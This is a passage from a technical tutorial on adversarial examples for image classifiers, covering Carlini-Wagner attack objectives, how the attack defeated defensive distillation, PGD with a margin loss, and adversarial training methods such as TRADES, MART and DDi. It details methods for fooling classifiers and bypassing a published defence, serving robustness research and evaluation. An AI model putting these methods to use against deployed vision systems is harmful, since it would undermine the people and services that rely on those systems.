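|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Difference of probabilities, stopping at zero | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Smoothed difference of probabilities | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
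| Logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| Difference of logits, stopping at zero | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Smoothed difference of logits | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The mean distances include only successful attacks, so an objective that failed on 82% of the hardest targets still shows a mean of just 2.93. Among the four objectives that always succeeded, the logit difference gave the smallest changes and cross-entropy the largest, by 25% on random targets. Three of the other objectives often found no adversarial example, so the results don't support Carlini and Wagner's claim that cross-entropy performed worst of all.

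Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that no single c suits these objectives throughout the search. As an image moves in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 in their tests. The target's probability therefore stays nearly flat at first, then climbs steeply. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. At the start, c has to be around a million to make the image move at all. Once the gradient grows, that same c makes f far outweigh the distance term, and the optimiser moves in whatever direction lowers f fastest.

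This accounts well for the objective based on the shortfall from 0.5, where the average c was indeed 10⁶. It is less convincing for cross-entropy. The gradient of −log p_t with respect to the target's logit has size 1 − p_t, which is almost 1 when the target is very unlikely, so the logarithm removes the flat start. The fifth objective also used a logarithm of the target's probability, and it did nearly as well as the logit difference. (Its printed formula takes the logarithm of a number that can't be positive, so its exact form is uncertain.)

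Another weakness, noted by Rony and colleagues, is that cross-entropy is unbounded and can dominate the distance term. It also keeps rewarding confidence after the label has flipped. On the two-pixel image, the margin loss gives the nearest error for any c of at least 0.0615, while cross-entropy gives it only when c is about 0.123. At c = 1, the minimum with cross-entropy lies at a distance of 0.43, almost four times as far as necessary. The binary search can correct for this, but it has to find c much more precisely.

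The method of keeping pixels valid mattered less. The first method clips the pixels after every step. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, although it enforces only the range from 0 to 1 and no perturbation budget. It can disturb optimisers with momentum, because clipping changes the image without updating the stored momentum. The second method clips inside the objective and leaves the variables themselves unclipped. A variable can then drift well outside the valid range, where its gradient is zero, and get stuck there. The third method, the tanh substitution, smooths out that flat region. With the logit difference as the objective and random targets, the mean distances were 3.41 with clipping after each step, 4.11 with clipping inside the objective and 3.47 with tanh. The tanh substitution is convenient, but on this evidence clipping after each step works just as well.

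### The L0 and L-infinity versions

An L0 attack is meant to change as few pixels as possible. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner start with every pixel free to change and remove pixels one at a time. They run the L2 attack, estimate how much each pixel contributed to lowering f (its gradient entry times its change), and freeze the pixel that contributed least, holding it at its original value. They repeat this, starting each run from the previous solution, until the L2 attack fails. On the two-pixel image, the change to the first pixel lowers m by 0.277 and the change to the second lowers it by 0.123. Freezing the second leaves a one-pixel attack that darkens the first by 0.133.

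The order in which the attack freezes pixels affects how many it changes in the end. A simpler rule, freezing whichever pixel had changed least, left 1.5 times as many altered pixels. The attack can also stop at a set of pixels that it can't reduce further, even though a smaller set exists. It still changed far fewer pixels than the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which starts with no pixels and adds the most influential ones. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 13 pixels on average, compared with 58 for the better of two JSMA variants.

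For L-infinity, Carlini and Wagner got very poor results when they replaced the squared distance with the largest change, ‖δ‖∞. This penalty acts only on the largest entry of δ. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty pushes down the first but not the second, which the f term can increase. One step later the changes may be 0.49 and 0.50, and the penalty now pushes down only the second. The search keeps alternating between the two, and the largest change hardly falls.

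They fixed this by penalising every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0), summed over the pixel values i

All the large changes now shrink together. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever a run succeeds with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the previous solution. It stops when it can no longer meet the threshold. The smallest L-infinity change that fools the two-pixel classifier is 0.08. After 23 reductions τ is 0.089, which the attack can still meet, but the next reduction lowers τ to 0.0798, which is out of reach. The final answer can therefore be up to about 11% too large, even if every optimisation is perfect.

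In both versions c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds.

### Distances against earlier attacks

Carlini and Wagner compared the L2 attack with DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, moves towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. They compared the L-infinity attack with iterative gradient sign, which takes the same signed steps as PGD but starts from the original image. Iterative gradient sign needs a budget, so they searched for the lowest ε at which it succeeded. The table gives mean distances for the easiest targets on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image.

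| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| Iterative gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |

These MNIST distances are smaller than those in the comparison of objectives, so figures from the two experiments should not be mixed.

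The L2 attack has a large advantage, a factor of five on CIFAR-10, but the L-infinity attack has only a small one. On CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign found closer examples than the L-infinity attack for the easiest targets, despite the paper's claim that the new attacks are never worse. The new attack did slightly better on harder targets. For the least likely class on ImageNet, it needed an average change of 0.01 and always succeeded, while iterative gradient sign needed 0.03 and succeeded 98% of the time.

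Carlini and Wagner also say they could give an ImageNet image any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. A one-level change is about 0.004, which matches the untargeted average. Targeting the least likely labels required a change of between two and three levels on average.

### How the attack broke defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design. The first trains with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, which spreads probability more evenly across the classes. The second trains at the same temperature, using the first network's output probabilities as labels, and runs at a temperature of 1 at test time. In the original tests on MNIST, the success rate of JSMA fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, so higher temperatures seemed to make the network safer.

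Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the size of the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, because it still has to produce confident predictions. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at T = 100. Without the division at test time, the softmax outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient through the softmax usually rounds to zero, the same problem that can stop PGD with cross-entropy. This stopped L-BFGS and DeepFool, although adversarial examples were still close by.

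L-BFGS worked again when it used the logit-based objective, which supports this diagnosis. Carlini and Wagner note that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also restore the attack's gradients. Neither change affects the network's predictions, so the network was already vulnerable and the attack had failed only because of its loss function.

Vanishing gradients don't explain every attack's failure on distilled networks. The version of JSMA that works on logits avoids the softmax, but it still failed. It treats a change in any logit as equally important, even when the class is so unlikely that the change doesn't affect the prediction, and larger logits make this error worse. FGSM kept failing even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

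The L2 attack always succeeded on distilled networks, but it needed larger changes than on undistilled ones. On random targets at T = 100, distillation raised the mean distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe the defence as adding almost nothing. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but the attack's success rate was still 100%, nowhere near 0.5%. On MNIST, the correlation between temperature and the distance to an adversarial example was −0.05 across temperatures from 1 to 100.

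They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients, by making adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and feeding them to a distilled one. With a low κ, many examples failed to transfer because they had barely crossed the first network's boundary. The transfer rate rose with κ and reached about 100% at κ = 40. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough. This test is useful whenever a defence might be blocking gradients, since the attacker needs only a similar undefended model. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, cites two other studies that defeated distillation, one with a modified JSMA and one with a black-box attack.

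### PGD with the margin loss

Many robustness tables have a column headed "CW" that doesn't come from the full attack. It comes from PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy. Each step is an ordinary PGD step, and only the gradient changes:

z = xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ (max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} − z_y))

The z on the left is the image before projection, and zᵢ and z_y on the right are logits. This attack has no constant c, tanh variable or distance term. It maximizes the error in the logits within a budget, so it is a version of PGD, and its results should be reported with other PGD results.

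| | Full Carlini-Wagner attack | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Norm, κ and the search over c | Norm, budget, step size and steps |
| Searches for | Smallest change that causes the error | Largest margin error within the budget |
| Natural result | A distance for each image | Accuracy at one budget |
| Gradients per image | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Usually tens to hundreds |

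"CW" accuracy reported at ε = 8/255 with 20 or 30 steps almost certainly comes from the PGD version, while mean or median distances probably come from the full attack. Each image's distance from the full attack can also be used to calculate accuracy at any budget in the same norm. That accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly and whose smallest adversarial change exceeds the budget. The two-pixel image, whose distance is 0.111, counts as robust at an L2 budget of 0.10 but not at 0.12.

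The margin loss helps PGD for the same reason that it defeated distillation. When the two-pixel classifier's logits are 1,000 times larger, PGD with cross-entropy never moves. The margin loss's gradient also becomes 1,000 times larger but keeps its signs, so PGD with that loss reaches (0.5, 0.5) in the usual four steps. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the gain can be small or absent, as it was in Mądry and colleagues' tests.

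In PGD, the loss's lower limit at −κ makes the gradient zero once the misclassification margin reaches κ. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the model makes a mistake. That is fine for a robustness test, but getting the largest margin within the budget requires removing the limit.

The margin loss can also keep the attack directed at one wrong class when another might be easier to reach within the budget. This happens because its gradient involves only the correct class and the wrong class with the highest current score. Running a targeted attack against each wrong class avoids this but takes more computation.

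### Newer minimum-distance attacks

The full L2 attack is slow. Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours to run it on 1,000 ImageNet images, about two minutes per image. Their replacement, the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), took under ten minutes and found smaller changes in the untargeted case.

DDN keeps the altered image on a sphere around the original and adjusts the radius at each step, so it has no constant c. Each step first moves the perturbation a fixed length along the cross-entropy gradient. DDN then shrinks the radius by a small fraction if the current image fools the model, or enlarges it by the same fraction if not. It rescales the perturbation to the new radius and clips the pixels. After the last step, it returns the closest image that fooled the model. Because DDN uses only the gradient's direction, it copes better with gradients that change greatly in size, although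 it can't recover a gradient that has rounded to zero. As few as 100 steps gave results comparable to the Carlini-Wagner attack.

In a broader comparison, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. For every image they recorded the smallest distance that any attack found, then scored each attack on how closely it approached those distances over the whole range of perturbation budgets. An attack that matched the smallest distance on every image would score 100.

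The table shows L2 scores on five CIFAR-10 models. Carlini-Wagner has two columns because its implementations differed so much. The table also includes DDN and two newer attacks, FMN and ALMA. FMN adapts a limit on the perturbation's size during the run, while ALMA adjusts the penalty during the run and so doesn't need a separate search over c. The columns for DDN, FMN and ALMA give the score of the best implementation on each model.

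| Model | Best Carlini-Wagner | Worst Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FMN | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.0 | 65.3 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 98.9 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 95.5 | 68.8 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 98.4 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 95.2 | 44.8 | 98.0 | 93.9 | 62.5 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.0 | 58.0 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 37.6 |
| Certified defence | 60.3 | 44.0 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 82.8 |

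On three of the models, the best Carlini-Wagner implementation comes within about three points of DDN, but it falls well behind on the certified defence. The choice of software library often matters more than the choice of attack. Two implementations differ by 50 points on the confidence-calibrated model, and no library was best on all five models. One cause is that some code backpropagates through the two logits separately, which uses two backward passes where one would do. A newer attack isn't always a safer choice either, since ALMA leads on two models and does badly on two others.

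These scores measure how well an attack does within a limited amount of computation. Cinà and colleagues had to cut the usual Carlini-Wagner settings, 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, to fit the 2,000 passes. With its usual number of steps, the attack might close much of the gap. Rony helped design DDN and ALMA, and another team member, Maura Pintor, helped design FMN. But the benchmark's code is public, so others can check the ranking.

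The case against the Carlini-Wagner attack is stronger for L-infinity distance. It was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10, and its weaker implementation had an average score of 62.5. On the confidence-calibrated model, one implementation fooled the network on every image but scored only 0.6 because its changes were much larger than necessary. Croce and Hein's adaptive version of PGD averaged 97.5 across the five models. It needs a budget, ε, so Cinà and colleagues doubled or halved ε until they had one value that worked and one that failed, then narrowed the gap by binary search. Anyone who already has a working PGD attack can get L-infinity distances the same way.

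## Building the training loop around PGD

Training with PGD means attacking each batch of images using the current model, then updating the model on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues derived this procedure from a single objective. Most settings in a training recipe determine how closely training approximates that objective and how much computation it takes.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the n training images. The adversarial version replaces each image's loss with the highest loss that any permitted change can produce:

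min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max{L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}

The maximum inside the sum is the inner maximisation, which PGD approximates for each image. The value of that maximum is the image's robust loss, and the outer minimisation lowers the average of these losses. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s.

The attacker chooses δ after the model's parameters are fixed, as in a white-box attack, so resisting one perturbation helps little if another within the budget still fools the model.

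If an image's robust loss is below log 2, about 0.693, the correct class has more than half the probability on every permitted version of the image, so no permitted change can make the model misclassify it. But PGD may miss the maximum loss, so a low loss on PGD examples doesn't prove that the robust loss is low.

### The loop

1. Batch: draw a batch of images with their labels, and apply any random crops and flips.
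2. Attack: run K steps of PGD on each image from one random start, using the current parameters.
3. Update: compute the average loss on the attacked images with their original labels, backpropagate to the parameters, and take one optimiser step. Treat the attacked pixels as constants.
4. Repetition: discard the attacked images and return to line 1.

Two mistakes are easy to make here. The first is failing to clear the stored parameter gradients before line 3. In many libraries, the attack's backward passes add to these gradients, so the update would include gradients from unfinished adversarial images. The second is the familiar mistake of centring the projection on the latest image. The PGD formula in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) contains this error, so it shouldn't be copied literally.

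One update on the two-pixel classifier shows what the loop does. Its margin is m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with w₁ = 3, w₂ = −2 and b = −0.6 before the update. PGD at ε = 0.1 moves the image from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.744. One gradient step on that image with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to about 3.026 and −1.974, and b to −0.548. The robust loss falls to 0.704, whereas a step on the original image would have lowered it only to 0.713. The step on the attacked image raises both weights equally, so their absolute values still add up to 5. A step on the original image would raise the first weight more than the second, bringing the sum to 5.008 and letting the attacker lower the margin slightly more.

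The loop makes new examples at every update because adversarial examples work best against the model they were computed on. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 50.0% after seven PGD steps against its own gradients. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples from a separately trained copy and 86.0% on those from an ordinarily trained network of the same design. If someone attacked the whole training set only once, before training, the resulting images would soon be easy for the model to classify.

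A robustness test benefits from many restarts, but Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a training batch, because each visit to an image draws a new random start. Over 100 epochs (full passes through the training set), an image gets 100 starts, each against the latest parameters. They also found that separate runs usually end at similar losses, so a single run is likely to give a fairly good answer. They did not report comparing one start with several during training.

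### Danskin's theorem

Line 3 holds the attacked image fixed while it computes the parameter gradient, even though the worst perturbation depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which an exact gradient doesn't require backpropagation through all K attack steps.

For one image, let φ(θ) be the robust loss. Suppose that L has a parameter gradient that varies continuously, and that the set of permitted perturbations is closed and bounded, as any budget of the usual kind is. If exactly one perturbation δ* gives the highest loss, then

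∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small movement of δ* has no first-order effect on the loss. If δ* lies inside the budget, the loss is flat there. If it lies on the edge, the moves that would raise the loss are outside the budget.

The formula holds for the two-pixel classifier. Its lowest margin within the budget is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). With w₁ positive and w₂ negative, the derivatives with respect to the weights are x₁ − ε and x₂ + ε. At ε = 0.1, both equal 0.5, the value of each pixel in the attacked image. Differentiating the margin with that image held fixed gives the same derivatives with less work.

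Several perturbations may tie for the highest loss. The theorem then gives only the rate at which φ changes as the parameters move in a direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), taken over all the tied perturbations δ*

Real networks don't meet these conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has a kink wherever a unit switches between the two. PGD also finds local maxima, which may not be global. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. For a local maximum, they shrink the permitted region until that maximum is the highest point in it, then apply the theorem there. This justifies expecting progress against the example PGD found, but not against all the other perturbations the budget allows.

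Other papers are more cautious. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when PGD only approximates the maximum, and relies instead on the good results of training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a version of the theorem that allows kinks but still needs a true maximiser. It adds that a wrong maximiser can give a zero gradient, and training then can't proceed.

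### An error in the corollary

Mądry and colleagues also claimed, as a corollary, that if δ* is any of the tied perturbations and its parameter gradient g isn't zero, then a small step along −g lowers the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023).

The published proof takes h = g and shows that the robust loss rises in that direction at a rate of at least ‖g‖². If the loss were smooth, it would therefore fall in the opposite direction. But a maximum of several functions can have a kink where the functions tie, and can rise in both directions from there. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* uses the absolute value |θ| as a counterexample. It equals the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0, choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step to the left raises the maximum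 just as a step to the right does.

In Cevher's example, θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction could have lowered the loss. The corollary can also fail when some direction would lower the loss. Suppose a model has two parameters and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with parameter gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1). With learning rate η, a step against the first gradient changes the parameters by (−η, 0). This lowers the first loss by η but raises the second, and therefore the robust loss, by 2η. A step against the second gradient lowers the second loss by 5η but raises the first by 2η, so the robust loss again rises by 2η. A step against the average of the two gradients, (−0.5, 0.5), still raises the first loss by 0.5η.

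Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), attacks the same image several times and combines the resulting gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the rule: use weights that are non-negative, add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Here the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the combined gradient is (0.1, 0.3). A step against it lowers both losses by 0.1η. (The full method also scales the combined gradient to length one.)

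The mistake is tempting because a weaker statement is true. If the loss is convex in θ for every perturbation, the gradient at any tied maximiser is a subgradient of the robust loss, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) sets out. A subgradient is the slope of a straight line or plane that touches the function at the current point and never lies above it. Its negative need not point downhill, so some steps can increase the loss, but optimisers can still use subgradients to reach a minimum.

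### Why training can still work

The counterexample rules out a guarantee for every step, but it doesn't show that a long series of PGD updates fails. Suppose both losses in the example with gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1) are linear in the parameters. The loop reruns the attack before each update and steps against the gradient of whichever loss is higher. Starting with the first gradient and breaking later ties in its favor produces the following changes, in multiples of η.

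| Updates | First loss | Second loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Seven of the ten updates go against the first gradient and three against the second, the same proportions as DDi's 0.7 and 0.3. The first update raises the robust loss, but after all ten it is lower by η, the same total decrease as from ten unscaled DDi steps. Regenerating the examples makes this possible, because with a fixed perturbation, training would keep lowering the first loss while the second rose.

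Exact ties may be rare on a real network, but near-ties behave similarly if the step is large enough. If the second loss in the example starts 0.01 below the first, a step against the first gradient lowers the robust loss only when η is less than 0.005. Cevher, who worked with Latorre on the DDi paper, presents evidence that such near-ties are common. Separate runs ended at different perturbations with similar losses, as in Mądry and colleagues' tests.

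The experiments don't yet justify replacing the standard loop. On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training early on, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. On networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which many recipes use, PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. DDi also takes more computation. With three examples per image and seven attack steps for each, it needs 24 forward and backward passes per update, compared with eight for PGD-7.

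DDi's scaling step can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* applied DDi to text classifiers and traced a large apparent gain to the scaling, which raised average confidence on adversarial examples from 86.16% to 99.91%. On film reviews, accuracy under a word-substitution attack was 61.07%. After the testers rescaled the logits so that confidence matched accuracy, the attack worked properly and accuracy fell to 23.08%. Gradient clipping, which shrinks a gradient only when it exceeds a limit, didn't make the model overconfident, so it is the safer way to control large updates.

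### The original recipes and results

Mądry and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers on MNIST, using ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of 0.01. It reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. For CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. The table compares three ways of training their wide residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers.

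| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 3.5% to 45.8%. The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, but it misclassified every PGD example. The PGD-trained network kept most of its robustness when the test attack had more steps than the training attack, so its robustness wasn't limited to the attack used in training. PGD with the margin loss was no more effective than PGD-20, leaving accuracy at 46.8%.

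These figures date from 2017, and later training methods have improved on them. A narrower version of the same network reached 79.4% accuracy on clean inputs and 43.7% under PGD-20, so part of the result came from model capacity.

Adversarial training also taught the MNIST network to threshold its input. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were in use, each with a single non-zero weight, and they passed on only the brightness above a certain level. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a blank pixel at 0 could rise by the full 0.3 and the filter would still output zero. Mądry and colleagues tried building such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled that network on every test image. MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels suit thresholds unusually well, so high robust accuracy on MNIST is weak evidence of robustness on photographs.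 The protection was also specific to the budget, and accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε exceeded 0.3.

### Settings for a current recipe

The settings below are common starting points for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, not proven optima.

| Setting | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Attack in training | 10 steps of 2/255, one random start |
| Budget schedule | Full budget throughout, or a linear rise over the first few epochs |
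| Batch normalisation | Evaluation mode for the attack, training mode for the update |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Weight averaging | Moving average with a decay of 0.999 |
| Clean images | None in the basic recipe |

Seven steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 14/255, slightly less than the 16/255 width of its allowed interval. From a uniform random start, one pixel in eight would be too far from a given end to reach it. Ten steps remove that limit and take moderately more compute. Training with too few steps can also produce a model that only appears robust. In the text experiments with DDi, a model trained with three attack steps had 61.07% accuracy under the word-substitution attack, but 23.08% after the testers corrected the model's confidence. The model trained with seven steps was more robust, with 31.21% accuracy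 after the correction, although it had only 40.06% before it.

Raising the budget gradually can help when the full attack is too strong for a new model to learn anything. The step size should rise in proportion, because at a budget of 1/255, steps of 2/255 would move most pixels from one end of their interval to the other. The final epochs need the full budget because the model has to withstand attacks of that size.

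Batch normalisation rescales signals inside the network by their mean and spread, which it takes from the current batch in training mode and from stored averages in evaluation mode. If the attack runs in training mode, each image's gradient depends on the other images in the batch, and half-finished adversarial images alter the stored averages. Running the attack in evaluation mode avoids both effects and targets the model as it will run at test time. The code should switch back to training mode for the update.

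Adversarial training is also harder to optimise. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues, in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, found that its gradients are larger and more variable than those of ordinary training, which slows gradient descent with momentum. They propose limiting how much each image contributes to the batch gradient. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argue that the ReLU activation function weakens adversarial training considerably because it is not smooth, and replace it with smooth approximations.

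Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero at each update, which discourages the model from memorising the training set. Smaller weights alone don't make the model robust. For example, halving w₁, w₂ and b in the two-pixel classifier halves both the margin and the attacker's effect on it, and leaves the decision boundary where it was.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the parameters and moves it a small way towards the current ones after each update:

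θ_avg ← 0.999 θ_avg + 0.001 θ

The attack and the update still use θ, and only testing uses θ_avg. The average smooths out back-and-forth movement like that in the ten-update example. Across those ten updates, the robust loss averaged 0.5η above its starting value, but the plain average of the ten parameter settings has a robust loss 0.1η below that starting value. Real networks don't have linear losses, so this example explains only why averaging might help. Averaging needs no extra gradient passes, only memory for another copy of the model.

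Mixing clean images into each batch usually favours clean accuracy, because part of the training is then on unattacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight to clean images, while Mądry and colleagues used only attacked ones. Yi and colleagues attack every image in a batch, then train on the attacked version of one half and the clean version of the other. They keep the attacks that move an image mostly along the directions in which natural images vary, and they estimate those directions with a separate network before training. They report better clean accuracy without a loss of robustness, in 1.24 times the training time of standard adversarial training. However, their stored estimates don't allow random crops and flips, and training without those may itself lower accuracy. In *Soft Adversarial Training Can Retain Natural Accuracy*, Sharma and Narayan (2022) left some CIFAR-10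 images clean and gained about 1.5 to 2 points of clean accuracy at ε of 4/255 and 8/255, but on a very small network whose overall accuracy was low.

### TRADES, MART and other losses

Standard adversarial training asks for the correct label on the attacked image. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits this into accuracy on the clean image and agreement between the clean and attacked predictions:

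−log p_y(x) + β · max{KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. A larger β puts more weight on stable predictions and less on clean accuracy, and β is commonly set to 6.

The TRADES attack maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The divergence has its minimum at the original image, where both it and its gradient are zero, so an attack without a random start never moves. The attack also ignores the label. On the two-pixel image with ε = 0.1, the divergence is 0.0307 at (0.5, 0.5), where the classifier is wrong, and 0.0288 at (0.7, 0.3), where it is right and more confident than before. Depending on its random start, a run can climb to the second point instead of the first. With β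 = 6, the TRADES loss at the first point is 0.513 + 6 × 0.0307 ≈ 0.697.

When the model misclassifies the clean image, the second term pulls the attacked prediction towards a wrong answer. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) raises this objection against methods that align the two predictions, and notes that adversarially trained models misclassify more clean images than normally trained ones.

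MART, which Wang and colleagues published in 2020, treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. It makes x′ with ordinary PGD and then minimises

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max{pᵢ(x′) : i ≠ y}) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second penalises confidence in the strongest wrong class, and the third is the TRADES divergence with a weight that depends on the clean image. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the clean image, the weight is 0.01λ; if it gives 0.10, the weight is 0.90λ. MART therefore applies the divergence most strongly where the clean prediction is worst, but its first two terms always use the true label and so work against the pull towards a wrong answer. On the two-pixel image with λ = 5, the first two terms are 0.744 each and the third is about 0.062, so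 the label terms make up nearly all of the loss.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to using one loss for both the attacker and the model. A misclassified image always has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, so the model can remove errors by lowering the loss far enough. But the attacker doesn't necessarily create errors by raising it, because with three or more classes the model may still classify the highest-loss image correctly. In their method, the attacker maximises the margin against each wrong class in turn and keeps the most successful result, and the model then trains on it with cross-entropy. Cevher's learning curves for this method show no robust overfitting. With ten classes and ten steps, the method needs nine attacks per update and about 91 passes instead of 11, which is hard to justify unless the gain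 is large.

### What PGD training costs

An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. PGD training adds one of each for every attack step, so an update with K attack steps takes K + 1 of each. That is eight times as many passes as ordinary training for PGD-7, 11 times for PGD-10, and 41 times for the original 40-step MNIST recipe. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches of 128, so one epoch of PGD-7 takes 3,128 forward-backward passes instead of 391.

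The increase in running time can be smaller if the code skips the parameter gradients during the attack. A full backward pass computes gradients for both the signals inside the network and the parameters, and each part takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. An attack step needs only the first part. Counting a forward pass as one unit, seven attack steps and an update take about 17 units, compared with three for an ordinary update, or about 5.7 times as much.

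*Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* points out that TRADES, like standard adversarial training, runs an iterative attack inside every update. TRADES and MART also need the clean image's prediction in the update, which adds roughly one more pass.

Replacing PGD with a single-step attack reduces the count to two passes but risks catastrophic overfitting. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, instead train on a selected subset of the images. Haldar and Song propose a second network that learns to produce the perturbations, so a new attack needs no gradient steps, but this network has to train alongside the classifier.

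## Using Carlini-Wagner examples in training

Training on Carlini-Wagner examples updates the model on the closest version of each image that it misclassifies, instead of the version with the highest loss within the permitted perturbation. This changes what the model learns from each update and can require thousands of times more computation.

### What a boundary example teaches

With κ at zero, moving an image past a tie between two classes does not improve the attack's objective, so the examples lie just past the decision boundary. At the tie, a two-class model has a p_y of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693, whichever image the attack started from.

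An example's influence on the parameter update depends on 1 − p_y, the size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logit margin m. This is only 0.007 for a clean image with m = 5, 0.5 at the boundary, and 0.993 for an image that the model misclassifies by a margin of 5. Pushing an image from the boundary deeper into the wrong class can therefore at most double this gradient. Raising κ to 5 achieves nearly all of that increase but requires a larger change to the image.

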